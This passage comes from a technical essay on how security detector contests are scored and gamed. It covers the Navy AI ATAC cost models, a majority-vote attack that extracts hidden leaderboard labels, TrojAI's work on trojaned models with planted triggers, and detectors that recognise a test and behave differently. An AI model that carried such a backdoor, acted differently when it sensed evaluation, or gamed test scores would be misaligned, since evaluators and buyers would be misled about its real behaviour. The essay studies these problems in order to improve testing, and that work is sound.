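It also fails if the number of malicious files is too high. The table below recalculates the annual costs for smaller numbers, using the average costs in *AI ATAC 1* and rounding to the nearest $100:

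| Product | 580 malicious files a year | 58 a year | 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | $332,500 | $40,300 | $11,100 |
| Tool 2 | $311,600 | $33,200 | $5,300 |
| Tool 3 | $291,300 | $33,100 | $7,300 |
| Tool 4 | $332,500 | $36,600 | $7,000 |
| Baseline 1 | $357,400 | $36,400 | $4,300 |
| Baseline 2 | $206,300 | $21,900 | $3,400 |
| No detector | $580,000 | $58,000 | $5,800 |

With a tenth as many malicious files, Tools 2 and 3 are almost tied. With a hundredth as many, Tool 2 is clearly the cheapest entrant, and the other three cost more than having no detector at all. Tool 3's higher recall is worth less when there is less malware to catch, but the tool still uses just as much computing power. Baseline 2 ranks first in every case, so that result is much more reliable than the order of the entrants.

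The researchers themselves have used quite different prices. Bridges and Oesch applied the same model in their earlier test of four commercial products, and all three sets of prices come from overlapping groups at Oak Ridge:

| | IARPA proposal | Bridges and Oesch | AI ATAC 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, per alert | $80 | $70.05 | $35.05 |
| Response, per detected attack | $400 | $280 | $140 |
| Maximum damage | $14,800 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
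| False alarms as costly as one missed attack | 185 | 29 | 29 |

The proposal's prices were for a different kind of attack, so they needn't match the others. But the Navy's contest priced both triage and response at half of what Bridges and Oesch estimated, even though the head of a security centre they consulted found their estimates reasonable.

Bridges and Oesch dealt with this uncertainty by plotting each product's cost over a range of possible damages. When the maximum damage was below about $300, having no detector was cheapest, because investigating and cleaning up after an attack cost more than the attack itself. A signature-based product was cheapest between about $300 and $2,300, and an ML-based network detector was cheapest above that. They also varied the share of malware that was unusually hard to detect and the damage that malware did, and the best product again depended on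 the estimate.

Contest organisers need to announce one set of prices in advance to award the money, but they should also report how far each price could change before a different product would win. A buyer who thinks the true price lies well inside that range can rely on the result, and one who doesn't will know which estimate to improve. Organisers should publish the separate measurements too, as *AI ATAC 1* does, so that buyers can score the products using their own prices.

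### Scoring analysts' opinions

The Navy's third contest, AI ATAC 3, was for products that gather alerts and logs in one place and automate parts of an investigation. Their value is hard to price because it depends on the people who use them, so the Navy's own analysts helped to judge them. The winner received its prize in November 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *NAVWAR Enterprise Announces Winner of Third Artificial Intelligence Prize Challenge* (2021).

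Analysts' opinions mattered before anyone had used the products. *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (Norem, Rice and colleagues, 2021) describes the first stage, in which analysts watched videos made by the vendors and rated 11 products from 1 to 5. To save time, each analyst was assigned only eight products, and the researchers predicted the missing ratings statistically. They calculated that they needed 59 analysts for about 30 people to compare each pair of products. The Navy decided that 19 was enough, which meant about 10 people per pair.

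Having fewer ratings per product made it much harder to tell good products from bad ones. The researchers had simulated two products with true average ratings of 3.65 and 2.93, a large difference on a five-point scale. One of the two statistical tests they favoured detected the difference in 81% of simulations with 30 ratings per product, but in only 23% with 10. Only six of the 11 products reached the second stage, so a good product with an unconvincing video could have been eliminated before anyone tried it.

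In the second stage, analysts used the six remaining products to investigate simulated incidents. Bridges and colleagues collected up to 75 measurements each time an analyst tested a product. Fifty-two were opinions: 32 survey ratings, and 20 interview answers that a language model scored by how positive they sounded. The other 23 measured performance, including how long an investigation took, how often the analyst switched between windows and how complete the final record was. A simple average of all 75 would give opinions more than two-thirds of the weight.

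The weighting mattered because the products ranked differently on participants' opinions and on performance. Participants strongly preferred one product, but its records were poor and its speed was mediocre. Another was the fastest and needed the least switching between windows, but got only average ratings. The U.S. Navy said the winner had the highest cumulative score across areas such as ranking alerts, taking in data and automating common tasks. The Navy didn't say in its announcement how much each area counted or how it combined opinions with performance.

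There is a good case for counting analysts' opinions, since a security centre may abandon a product that its analysts dislike, however well it tests. But opinions can change once analysts use a product. In a survey before the tests, analysts wanted automation more than any other feature. After using the products, several worried that too much was automated, and one wanted to be able to review records before the software closed a case. Ratings based on a vendor's video can't reflect problems that analysts notice only in use.

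Bridges and colleagues also had participants investigate incidents without any of the six products. On average, none of the products slowed investigations and four clearly sped them up, but all six led to less complete and accurate records than using no product. A scoring rule would have favoured buying one of the faster products if it counted only speed, and buying none if it counted only the records. The researchers thought better configuration and training could probably fix the records, but each vendor had only 13 working days to prepare and install its product for the contest.

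## Detectors tuned to the test

Even a well-chosen scoring rule can produce a misleading ranking if some products score well because of preparation that won't help them in use. Deleting the padding from the Cyber Grand Challenge's binaries, as some entrants did, was preparation of this kind, but most kinds are harder to judge. Developers are supposed to prepare a detector for malware before it is deployed, so an organiser who banned all preparation would be testing a different product from the one people use.

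### Five kinds of preparation

| What the detector or its maker does | When it is unfair | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a network's normal traffic | Some products get more time than others | The detector works on a network it has studied |
| Trains on malware that reappears in the test | Only some makers could get the files | It recognises known malware |
| Prepares for an attack type announced in advance | Only some makers hear the announcement | It handles attacks its maker expected |
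| Learns from repeated scores on one test | Some makers get more scores than others | Less than it seems to, because the score is too high |
| Behaves differently when it recognises a test | Whenever the maker intended it | Little about ordinary use |

Part of a network detector's job is to learn what normal traffic looks like. The tools in the Navy's second contest spent weeks doing this, as a buyer's copy would after installation. This is fair if every tool gets the same amount of time, but the results apply only to detectors that have already learned the network's normal traffic. They don't show how a detector would perform in its first week, or what would happen if an intruder were already active while it was learning. In that case, the detector may come to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

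### Known and new malware in the Navy's first contest

About 98% of the malicious files in the Navy's first contest were public, so a vendor could have collected many of them years earlier and trained its product on them. The other 1,000 or so malicious files were zero-day samples. All of them were Windows programs, so the right comparison is with the roughly 26,000 public malicious files of that type. *AI ATAC 1* gives the recall on both groups:

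| Product | Recall on public programs | Recall on zero-day programs | Zero-day recall as a share of public recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 80.7% | 45.5% | 56% |
| Tool 2 | 87.9% | 40.1% | 46% |
| Tool 3 | 59.8% | 38.1% | 64% |
| Tool 4 | 71.0% | 27.8% | 39% |
| Network detector | 90.8% | 59.4% | 65% |
| Stand-alone algorithm | 93.6% | 59.7% | 64% |
| Baseline 1 (signature-based) | 68.2% | 3.8% | 6% |
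| Baseline 2 (signature-based) | 76.6% | 4.4% | 6% |

The six ML-based products caught 60% to 94% of the public programs but only 28% to 60% of the zero-days. The two signature-based products caught 68% and 77% of the public programs but only about 4% of the zero-days. The ML-based products therefore caught roughly ten times as many zero-days, but even the best of them missed 40%.

The order of the four entrants also changed. Tool 2 had the highest recall on public programs and Tool 1 had the highest on zero-days, while Tool 3 rose from a distant last place to third. Tool 1's lead over Tool 2 on the zero-days is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance if the files are independent. Tool 2's two-point lead over Tool 3 could easily be due to chance. The zero-days had almost no effect on overall recall because they made up only 2% of the malware. Missing all of them would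 have lowered an entrant's overall recall by less than one percentage point.

Commercial testers have published much better figures. *AI ATAC 1* cites results from April 2022 in which the testing company AV-Test gave 17 of 20 products full marks and put the industry's average recall on zero-day files at 99.8%. Part of the difference may come from the Navy's ban on internet access. Testers also define "zero-day" differently. *AI ATAC 1* describes an academic study in which researchers made 120 zero-day samples by disguising two known ransomware programs. Each disguised copy is a new file, but a detector may already contain a great deal of information about the program inside it.

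### Why recall fell on the new files

The products may have done worse on the zero-days because they had no earlier exposure to those files, or because the files would have been harder to recognise even with it. Lack of exposure explains nearly all of the difference for the signature-based products, which can recognise a new file only if it shares something with an old one.

The cause is less clear for the ML-based products. They may have trained on many of the public files, so that their recall on those files is partly memory. But the zero-days came from a different source, and they may have been better disguised or of less common kinds. All eight products missed the same 23% of the zero-days, compared with 2% of the public programs. Harder zero-days would produce that gap, but so would training on the public files, which every vendor could have done. Single products also caught some of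 the difficult files. The network detector caught 86 zero-days that no other product caught, the stand-alone algorithm 61 and Tool 3 another 35.

An organiser could separate the two explanations by building a reference detector whose training data excluded both groups of files and close variants of them. If this detector caught 70% of the public programs and 68% of the zero-days, the two groups would be about equally hard to detect, so exposure would explain most of the commercial products' decline. If it caught 70% and 40%, the zero-days would be harder to detect. Building the detector would take far less work than the 800,000 trials that the Navy's contest required.

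Buyers benefit from a detector's exposure to public malware. Most products receive updates, so a company that encounters a virus a month after everyone else is better protected if its vendor has already seen it. Recall on public files is therefore a reasonable guide to protection against common malware, as long as the vendor keeps collecting samples, but it is a poor guide for an organisation that expects attackers to write new malware to target it.

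Bridges and Oesch also used the zero-day files from the Navy's contest in their own test of four products, including the same network detector. They too found that ML-based products caught about 40% of the zero-days and signature-based products about 4%. Because the two tests shared files, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Each reuse also increases the risk that a hidden file will reach a vendor, although the Navy's contest limited that risk by keeping the products offline.

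### What repeated scores give away

An organiser may keep the test files secret but let entrants submit new versions and see their scores. Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, and an entrant can combine many scores to gain a large advantage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) calculates how large that advantage can be.

They began with entries that don't depend on earlier scores. If k such entries take a test of n files, the chance that any measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives:

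ε = √(ln(40k) ÷ 2n)

With 4,000 files, the margin is 2.1 percentage points for a single entry and 3.6 points for 1,000 entries. The margin scales roughly as √(log k / n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of files, so having many entrants does little harm.

The guarantee no longer holds once entrants choose each entry in the light of earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject at all:

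1. Submit many lists of random guesses, one guess for each test item.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each list that scores above 50% does so by luck, but it still agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than it disagrees. A majority vote adds up these small advantages, so the error now grows roughly as √(k / n). The table shows the expected scores on a test of 4,000 files, half of them malicious, calculated with a normal approximation. The entrant's true accuracy is 50% in every case.

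| Random entries submitted | Best single score | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack using 4,000 labels for the leaderboard and holding out another 8,000. The attack raised the leaderboard score well above chance, but the same entry stayed at about 50% on the held-out labels.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, lets entrants see the test items and submit a list of answers. Detector contests can hide the files, but the attack still works. An entrant can write a program that computes a random-looking verdict from each file's contents, and change one number in the program to get a new set of guesses. The entrant can then build a final version that takes the majority vote of the programs that scored best by chance, without ever seeing a file. An entrant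 with a real detector could use this trick on just the files the detector can't classify confidently, which would be harder to notice.

Scores can rise in this way without anyone cheating. A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps each change that improves the score is carrying out a mild version of the attack, and may believe that the detector is getting better.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less to entrants about their scores. It compares each new entry with the same entrant's best previous one. If the new entry is better by more than a set margin, the entrant sees its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old score again and learns only that the new entry wasn't a clear improvement.

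This defeats the majority-vote attack because random lists seldom beat the previous best. Each list that does sets a higher score for the next one to beat, so even thousands of guesses produce only a handful of new scores to learn from. The guaranteed limit on the error grows as the cube root of (log k / n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of files. For 1,000 entries and 4,000 files, ignoring constant factors, that is 0.12, compared with 0.04 for entries that don't depend on earlier scores and 0.5 for the attack on an ordinary leaderboard.

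A second version of the Ladder calculates the margin, so the organiser doesn't have to guess it. A new entry must beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If two versions of a detector disagree on 400 of 4,000 files, the standard error is about √(400 / 4,000) ÷ √4,000, or half a percentage point, so the new version must get at least 20 more files right than the old one. The drawback is that an entrant who makes a real improvement of 10 files won't find out.

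The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. If a vendor had ten accounts, the organiser would need about ten times as many files for the same guarantee. The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge qualifier worried about fake teams for a similar reason. A security vendor could get extra accounts by entering through subsidiaries or through other companies that sell its engine.

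### How often this happens in practice

Real contests have shown much less overfitting than the theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues studied about a hundred Kaggle competitions in 2019. Kaggle bases its public ranking on one part of the test data and its final, private ranking on another, so the researchers could compare entrants' scores on the two parts. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that entrants' public ranks predicted their private ranks remarkably well, which surprised its authors.

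Blum and Hardt saw the same thing when they replayed a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, which had 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder barely changed the top ten. Chance was a bigger problem for that ranking than overfitting. On 8,400 photographs that had not affected the public ranking, only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the first-placed one, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

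A recent experiment helps to explain why rankings hold up. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five standard tasks. For each of eight model designs per task, they repeatedly trained 30 versions with randomly chosen settings. They picked one version by its score on separate validation data and another by its score on the test, which textbooks forbid. Picking by test score inflated the results, but usually by less than other sources of random variation. When they picked by test score for every design, the designs ranked in almost the same order as when they picked by validation score. Comparing a design tuned on the test with one tuned on separate data was unfair, because only the first had an inflated score.

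This is reassuring about modest, honest tuning that everyone does equally. But thirty attempts at random settings are far fewer and less targeted than a thousand attempts to extract hidden labels, and large prizes give entrants more reason to try extracting them. Fregonara and colleagues cite a case in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test, reached the top ranks of a set of drug-discovery leaderboards.

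Chatbot Arena shows what can happen when access is unequal. On this public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a chess-style rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

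To measure the effect of a second attempt, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. But a company that can publish only the better score rises in the ranking without improving its model. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above its true level on average. Meta's versions weren't identical, so some of its gain from choosing among them would have been a real improvement.

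Companies with more versions on the leaderboard also collect more of its users' questions, which they can train on. In the researchers' experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

The Kaggle and Chatbot Arena findings are compatible because every Kaggle team worked under the same limits and a separate part of the data decided the result, while Chatbot Arena had neither protection. A detector contest could resemble either, and it has less room for error than most because the gaps between good products can be small. In the Navy's first contest, Tools 1 and 4 were one percentage point apart in recall, a gap that a vendor could have closed with a few extra attempts.

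### One sealed run

The simplest protection is to give no scores until the contest is over. Each vendor submits one version, and the organiser runs them all once on files that no entrant has seen, so vendors can't adjust their detectors in response to the scores. *AI ATAC 1* came close to this design, although most of its files were public and vendors just didn't know which ones the laboratory had chosen.

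In a sealed run, k is just the number of products. With 12 products and 1,000 zero-day samples, the organiser can be 95% sure that every measured recall is within 5.6 percentage points of the true one. With 50,000 malicious files, the margin is 0.8 points. On a standing leaderboard with the same 1,000 samples, someone could make random guesses look about 71% accurate by submitting 1,000 sets of them.

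In a sealed run, vendors can lose points for trivial faults, as happened in the AI Cyber Challenge when a bug in one team's submission code ruined its score for patches. The organiser can reduce this risk by holding an unscored rehearsal on separate files, which lets vendors check that their products start and report correctly without revealing the hidden labels.

The organiser needs new files for the next contest. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), advises organisers who run a series of contests to prepare several test sets and retire one after each round. Entrants can then use the retired set for practice. Retiring test sets is difficult in detector contests because zero-day samples are scarce and stop being zero-day as soon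 as the organiser releases them.

### TrojAI's withheld models

The US government's TrojAI programme tried to keep the benefits of frequent feedback without letting entrants overfit. IARPA ran it from 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, did the testing. Its detectors examined AI models instead of files, looking for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can set off with a particular input, the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

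For most rounds the testers published the training models, kept the test models on NIST's machines and reserved a third group of models, the holdout. Teams sent in their detectors as packaged software, which NIST ran without a network connection. A team could submit about every 12 hours and see its score on the test models. A team that had learned the test models' labels from its scores would do better on the test models than on the holdout, so the testers used the holdout to check the scores.

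The organizers needed the holdout because limiting submissions wasn't enough. The image classification round of February 2021 had 288 test models. A team submitting random guesses every 12 hours for 90 days would get 180 scores. If those scores were simple accuracy, the majority-vote attack would raise the team's accuracy on the test models from 50% to about 67%, while its accuracy on the holdout would stay at 50%.

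The teams don't seem to have done anything like this. In that round, Reese and colleagues found that the teams they examined often did better on the published training models than on the hidden test and holdout models, but not significantly better on the test models than on the holdout models. Feedback even helped one team overfit less. Three of its early submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden groups. Its next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round's target.

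A withheld test set protects against entrants who learn its answers, but not against those who learn how the organiser makes its tests. The test and holdout models in each round came from the same process, so a detector that relied on the testers' habits would do equally well on both. When the testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on models from the other two, many did badly. One team's detector performed well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors did better on models from other rounds, so specialisation wasn't inevitable.

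Teams also tuned their detectors to the scoring rule. At first, the main measure was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of having a trojan, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, 6.9 for 0.999 and infinite for 1. Teams quickly learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them find more trojans. The programme later switched to a measure that depends only on how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones, so capping no longer helped.

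The design became harder to maintain as AI models grew. A round on large language models in April 2024 had 12 test models and no holdout. With so few models, each correct answer adds more than eight percentage points to a detector's accuracy.

### NIST's standing test service

NIST opened a broader service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in the summer of 2026. According to NIST (2026), organisations contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models for NIST to run on them, and evaluations began in August. None of the first three tasks involves security. They cover controlling quantum devices, checking variations in the human genome and recognising emergencies in images, with between 641 and 10,000 test items each.

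The service could suit detectors. NIST intends to make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data, so an agency might contribute malware from its own networks without showing it to any vendor. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST also posts every submitted system's results under the submitting organisation's name. If it applies that rule to every version, a company couldn't test 27 versions and publish only the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena.

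But AITE is a standing leaderboard, and NIST plans to keep accepting models indefinitely. Its road map sets no limit on how often a developer may resubmit and includes no reserve set like TrojAI's holdout. Scores on a task could therefore become less reliable the longer it stays in use. NIST already warns users in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though it hopes some generalisation will be possible once the service has many more of them.

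### MITRE's announced attackers

In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE imitates the methods of real hacking groups and tells vendors in advance which groups it has chosen. Vendors can look up those groups' known methods in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, and prepare for them. This is fair, since every participant gets the same notice. It may also help customers, because a vendor that closes a gap before the test closes it for them too.

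Advance notice changes what the results show. Suppose a product detects 60% of the steps in an unfamiliar attack and 90% once its maker has prepared for it. If every vendor prepares, the evaluation measures how well they prepared, and the product may detect only 60% of the steps when a different group attacks a buyer. MITRE could instead announce ten groups and imitate two drawn at random. A vendor with time to prepare for only two of the ten would then expect to detect 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%, which is much closer to the 60% its customers would get against an unexpected attacker. A vendor with time to prepare for all ten would still score 90%.

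Preparation is also expensive, and each vendor has more reason to pay for it if its rivals do. Longer notice gives vendors more time to spend money on it. Microsoft and two other vendors stayed out of the 2025 evaluation because of the resources it took, though they didn't single out the cost of preparing for the announced groups. A sealed test with no announced attacker would require less special preparation, but vendors might be even less willing to enter because they couldn't influence the published results.

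### Products that recognise a test

Hiding the test files doesn't help if a product can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently. Some malware already does this by staying inactive outside the right environment, and a detector could look for similar clues. In the Navy's first contest, the detector ran on a fresh machine without internet access, on which a single file soon arrived. Its maker could have programmed it to flag files far more readily under those conditions. It would then have caught more malware but raised more false alarms, which customers would not have tolerated but the Navy's scoring rule penalised only lightly.

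Test recognition doesn't have to be deliberate. Some detectors may adjust their sensitivity to how much malware they have recently encountered. Half of the files in the Navy's first contest were malicious, so such a detector would flag files more readily during the test than in an office. Resetting the virtual machines would undo that adjustment, unless the detector stored its history on a central appliance. There is no evidence that any entrant gained from this. A detector built on a language model could respond to subtler clues, such as an invented company name or an implausibly tidy set of user accounts.

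A product can also behave well in every test and fail in use. TrojAI's testers built malware detectors of this kind, including some for PDF files. They added a trigger, a particular combination of file properties, to some benign training files so that the detector would learn to treat it as a sign of safety. An attacker who knew the trigger could add it to a malicious PDF to get it past the detector. In a contest whose files didn't contain the trigger, the detector would seem normal.

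An organiser can check for test recognition by running the same files in the laboratory and on machines in everyday use, with enough isolation to keep the malware from doing harm. Suppose a detector with the same settings gave different verdicts on 100 files, flagging 90 only in the laboratory and 10 only on the everyday machines. McNemar's test would give a z of (90 − 10) ÷ √100 = 8, a far larger difference than chance would plausibly produce. The check would not expose a trojan in the detector, because the trigger would be missing in both places.

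## Whether a ranking holds on other networks and at other times

A product can win a fair contest without being tuned to the test and still be a poor choice for a particular network. The fourth premise requires a ranking to hold for the inputs users encounter, which differ between organisations. The published details of the Navy's first contest are enough to work out how its products would have ranked on a different mix of files.

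### The same test with a different mix of files

Windows programs made up 54% of the malicious files in *AI ATAC 1*. Most of the others were text files, web pages, PDFs and compressed archives. The table gives the six endpoint products' recall on all the malicious files and on four of the ten file types:

| Product | All malicious files | Windows programs | PDFs | Text files | Compressed files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
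| Baseline 2 | 64.9% | 73.9% | 92.3% | 40.6% | 44.6% |
| Tool 3 | 50.6% | 59.0% | 59.7% | 34.3% | 32.0% |
| Baseline 1 | 48.7% | 67.0% | 0% | 59.2% | 5.3% |
| Tool 2 | 46.8% | 86.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Tool 4 | 45.8% | 69.4% | 33.8% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| Tool 1 | 44.8% | 79.4% | 0% | 0% | 31.6% |

On a network where all malware arrived as Windows programs, Tool 2 would rise from fourth to first and Tool 1 from last to second, while Tool 3 would fall from second to last. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six products, 10 would change order. The Navy's cost formula would also favour a different entrant from Tool 3, which was the cheapest of the four entrants in the contest. With 580 malicious programs a year and a charge of $1,000 for each one missed, Tool 2's misses would cost about $80,000 and Tool 3's about $238,000.

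Both orders come from the same fair test. Every product received the same files under the same conditions, and the verdicts on Windows programs are just a subset of the verdicts behind the overall result. A product's overall recall is a weighted average:

overall recall = sum over file types of (share of malicious files × recall on that type)

The recalls depend on the product, but the organiser chooses the shares. Tool 2 caught 86% of the Windows programs and less than 1% of everything else. Tool 3 caught 59% of the programs and 41% of everything else. If p is the share of malicious files that are Windows programs, the two tools have equal recall when:

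0.862p + 0.008(1 − p) = 0.590p + 0.409(1 − p)

Tool 2 ties with Tool 3 when the share of Windows programs, p, is about 0.60. In the test p was 0.54, so about six more percentage points would have put Tool 2 ahead. At about 0.81 it would have overtaken Baseline 2 as well. The researchers based the shares on VirusTotal's mix, which is a sensible average, but a particular organisation's mix may be quite different.

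Some comparisons hardly depend on the mix of file types. Baseline 2 caught more malware than Tool 4 on eight of the ten types, tied with it at zero on Java archives, and trailed it by 1.4 percentage points on images. It would therefore beat Tool 4 on almost any network that mainly receives public malware, although Tool 4 was much better on the zero-day samples. This result is firmer than either product's overall rank, but only the results by file type show it.

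### DARPA's simulated Air Force base

Long before the Navy's contests, researchers were arguing about whether detector scores carry over to other networks. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA by giving several research groups the same recorded traffic. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000), in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, describe how programs imitated hundreds of people on a fictional Air Force base sending email, browsing websites and logging in to other machines. The organisers modelled the amount and mix of traffic on those of a real base, launched attacks and labelled the results. Simulation let them attack machines without disrupting a working base and share the recordings without exposing private messages.

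The 1998 test had more than 300 attacks of 38 types. For denial of service and remote break-ins, the systems detected roughly 80% of the attack types they had trained on but fewer than 25% of the new ones. In 1999 the organisers used 58 attack types, and every system missed 10 of them completely. The recordings became a standard resource, and more than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 set by the time Lippmann and colleagues wrote.

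In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that nobody outside the project could tell whether the traffic was realistic. The organisers said it resembled traffic from Air Force bases, but they published almost none of the statistics to support this. This matters most for false alarms, because background traffic causes them. McHugh also pointed out that the developers had run their own systems and adapted the data to suit them, so the comparison may have been less uniform than it seemed.

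McHugh quotes a warning from Stephen Moshier, who had worked on programs that pick out particular words in recorded speech. Researchers in that field compared techniques by applying all of them to the same recordings. Moshier found the results generally invalid, because "changing to a different test corpus changed the experimental outcome". Using the same recordings for every technique did not produce a stable ranking until the researchers used far more data.

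In 2003, Mahoney and Chan found specific faults in the 1999 recordings. Every internet packet carries a counter called "time to live", which each router on its path reduces by one. Many attack packets had counter values of 126 or 253. These values never appeared in the attack-free traffic, where 127 and 254 were common, so a detector could flag those values without recognising anything about an attack. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, the values were no longer unusual and the detectors they tested caught fewer attacks.

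Clues like this can change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores. The odd counter values would help a detector that reads packet headers but not one that reads only message contents. The Navy's researchers tried to remove such clues from their own tests, but Lincoln Laboratory's evaluators had also been careful, and outsiders still found a clue they had missed. *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mell, Hu and colleagues, 2003), which several of those evaluators wrote with NIST staff, acknowledged that the field had no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems.

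Better simulation may not solve the problem. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson argued that real traffic varies too much for one site to represent others. Even on one network, the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change greatly within hours. Traffic on a small laboratory network also differs in kind from the combined traffic of thousands of users. Sommer and Paxson recommended testing on real traffic from large networks, ideally several.

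Their argument applies most strongly to detectors that learn what is normal on a network and flag departures from it. It is weaker for file detectors, because a malicious program contains the same bytes wherever it arrives. It also doesn't establish whether the order of products would change. If every detector lost 20 percentage points of recall on a new network, the published scores would mislead a buyer, but the top-ranked product would still be the best.

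### Moving detectors between networks

Recent studies have repeatedly found that detectors score lower on a new network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), which reviews several of these studies, calls such failures a recurring property of network intrusion detection. Fewer results show whether the ranking of detectors also changes.

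Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, used two public sets of recordings, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018. They come from different simulated networks but contain similar attacks, many of them made with the same tools. Campos scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

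Many researchers shuffle all the connections in a set of recorded network traffic and train detectors on a random 70% of them. Using this method on the 2017 recordings, Campos got F1 scores as high as 0.997. But one attack can produce thousands of almost identical connections, so the detectors had trained on near-copies of the test items. When Campos tested only on attacks left out of the training, the best score fell to 0.596.

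The table compares random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. A random forest builds its trees independently, while XGBoost builds them in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For the tests within one set of recordings, the table shows each method's best result from four settings.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random forest F1 | XGBoost F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
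| 2017 | Held-out attacks from 2017 | 0.519 | 0.596 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.776 | 0.381 |
| 2018 | Held-out attacks from 2018 | 0.767 | 0.580 |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.459 | 0.274 |

The order reversed for the detectors trained on the 2017 network. XGBoost, which had won on that network, caught 24% of the malicious connections on the 2018 network, while the random forest caught 68%. For the detectors trained on the 2018 network, the scores fell but the order stayed the same. Campos also had the detectors name the type of attack, a harder task, and XGBoost won all four of those comparisons. The order therefore changed in one case out of four, though that change was large.

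Correcting the data changed the scores but not the ranking. Other researchers had reprocessed the 2017 recordings to fix wrong labels and badly divided connections. On the corrected data, XGBoost's best F1 rose from 0.596 to 0.949 and the random forest's from 0.519 to 0.905. Neither method had improved, so a published score can depend heavily on the quality of the labels.

Thresholds may explain part of the reversal. XGBoost's alerts on the 2018 network were 99.6% correct, so its threshold may have been too high there. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) documents this problem for traffic that changed over time. Two of its detectors kept an AUC of about 0.85, meaning they scored a random malicious input above a random benign one about 85% of the time, but they caught only 8% of attacks at their old thresholds.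 A vendor could recover much of that loss by adjusting the threshold after installation. But a detector moved from the 2017 network to the 2018 one had an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would have made it useful there.

Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*. They tested three detectors for the internal network that connects a car's electronic parts, using eight sets of recordings. One detector learns which conditions in the car normally occur together (association rules), another learns the usual order of messages, and the third draws a boundary around normal message statistics (a one-class support vector machine). The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the eight sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's recall and the share of benign inputs it passes, so guessing would score 50%.

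| Recordings | Association rules | Message order | One-class support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opel Astra | 50.0% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Renault Clio | 90.0% | 71.0% | 87.2% |
| Volvo V40 | 67.6% | 99.8% | 56.6% |
| Car on a dynamometer | 57.8% | 55.6% | 96.5% |

Association rules scored 50% on the Opel, no better than guessing, but 90% on the Renault, where they narrowly came first. The two cars faced identical attacks, so differences in their normal traffic probably explain the change. By this measure, each of the three detectors won on at least two of the eight sets. One of the message-order detector's two wins was on the Volvo recordings, which came from the researchers who had proposed the method.

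Koltai and colleagues mostly left the detectors at their default settings, so expert configuration might have reduced the differences. They chose not to tune the detectors for each car because they thought a product that needed this for every new vehicle would be hard to use. The Navy's contest, by contrast, let vendors help with installation.

### Testing detectors on later files

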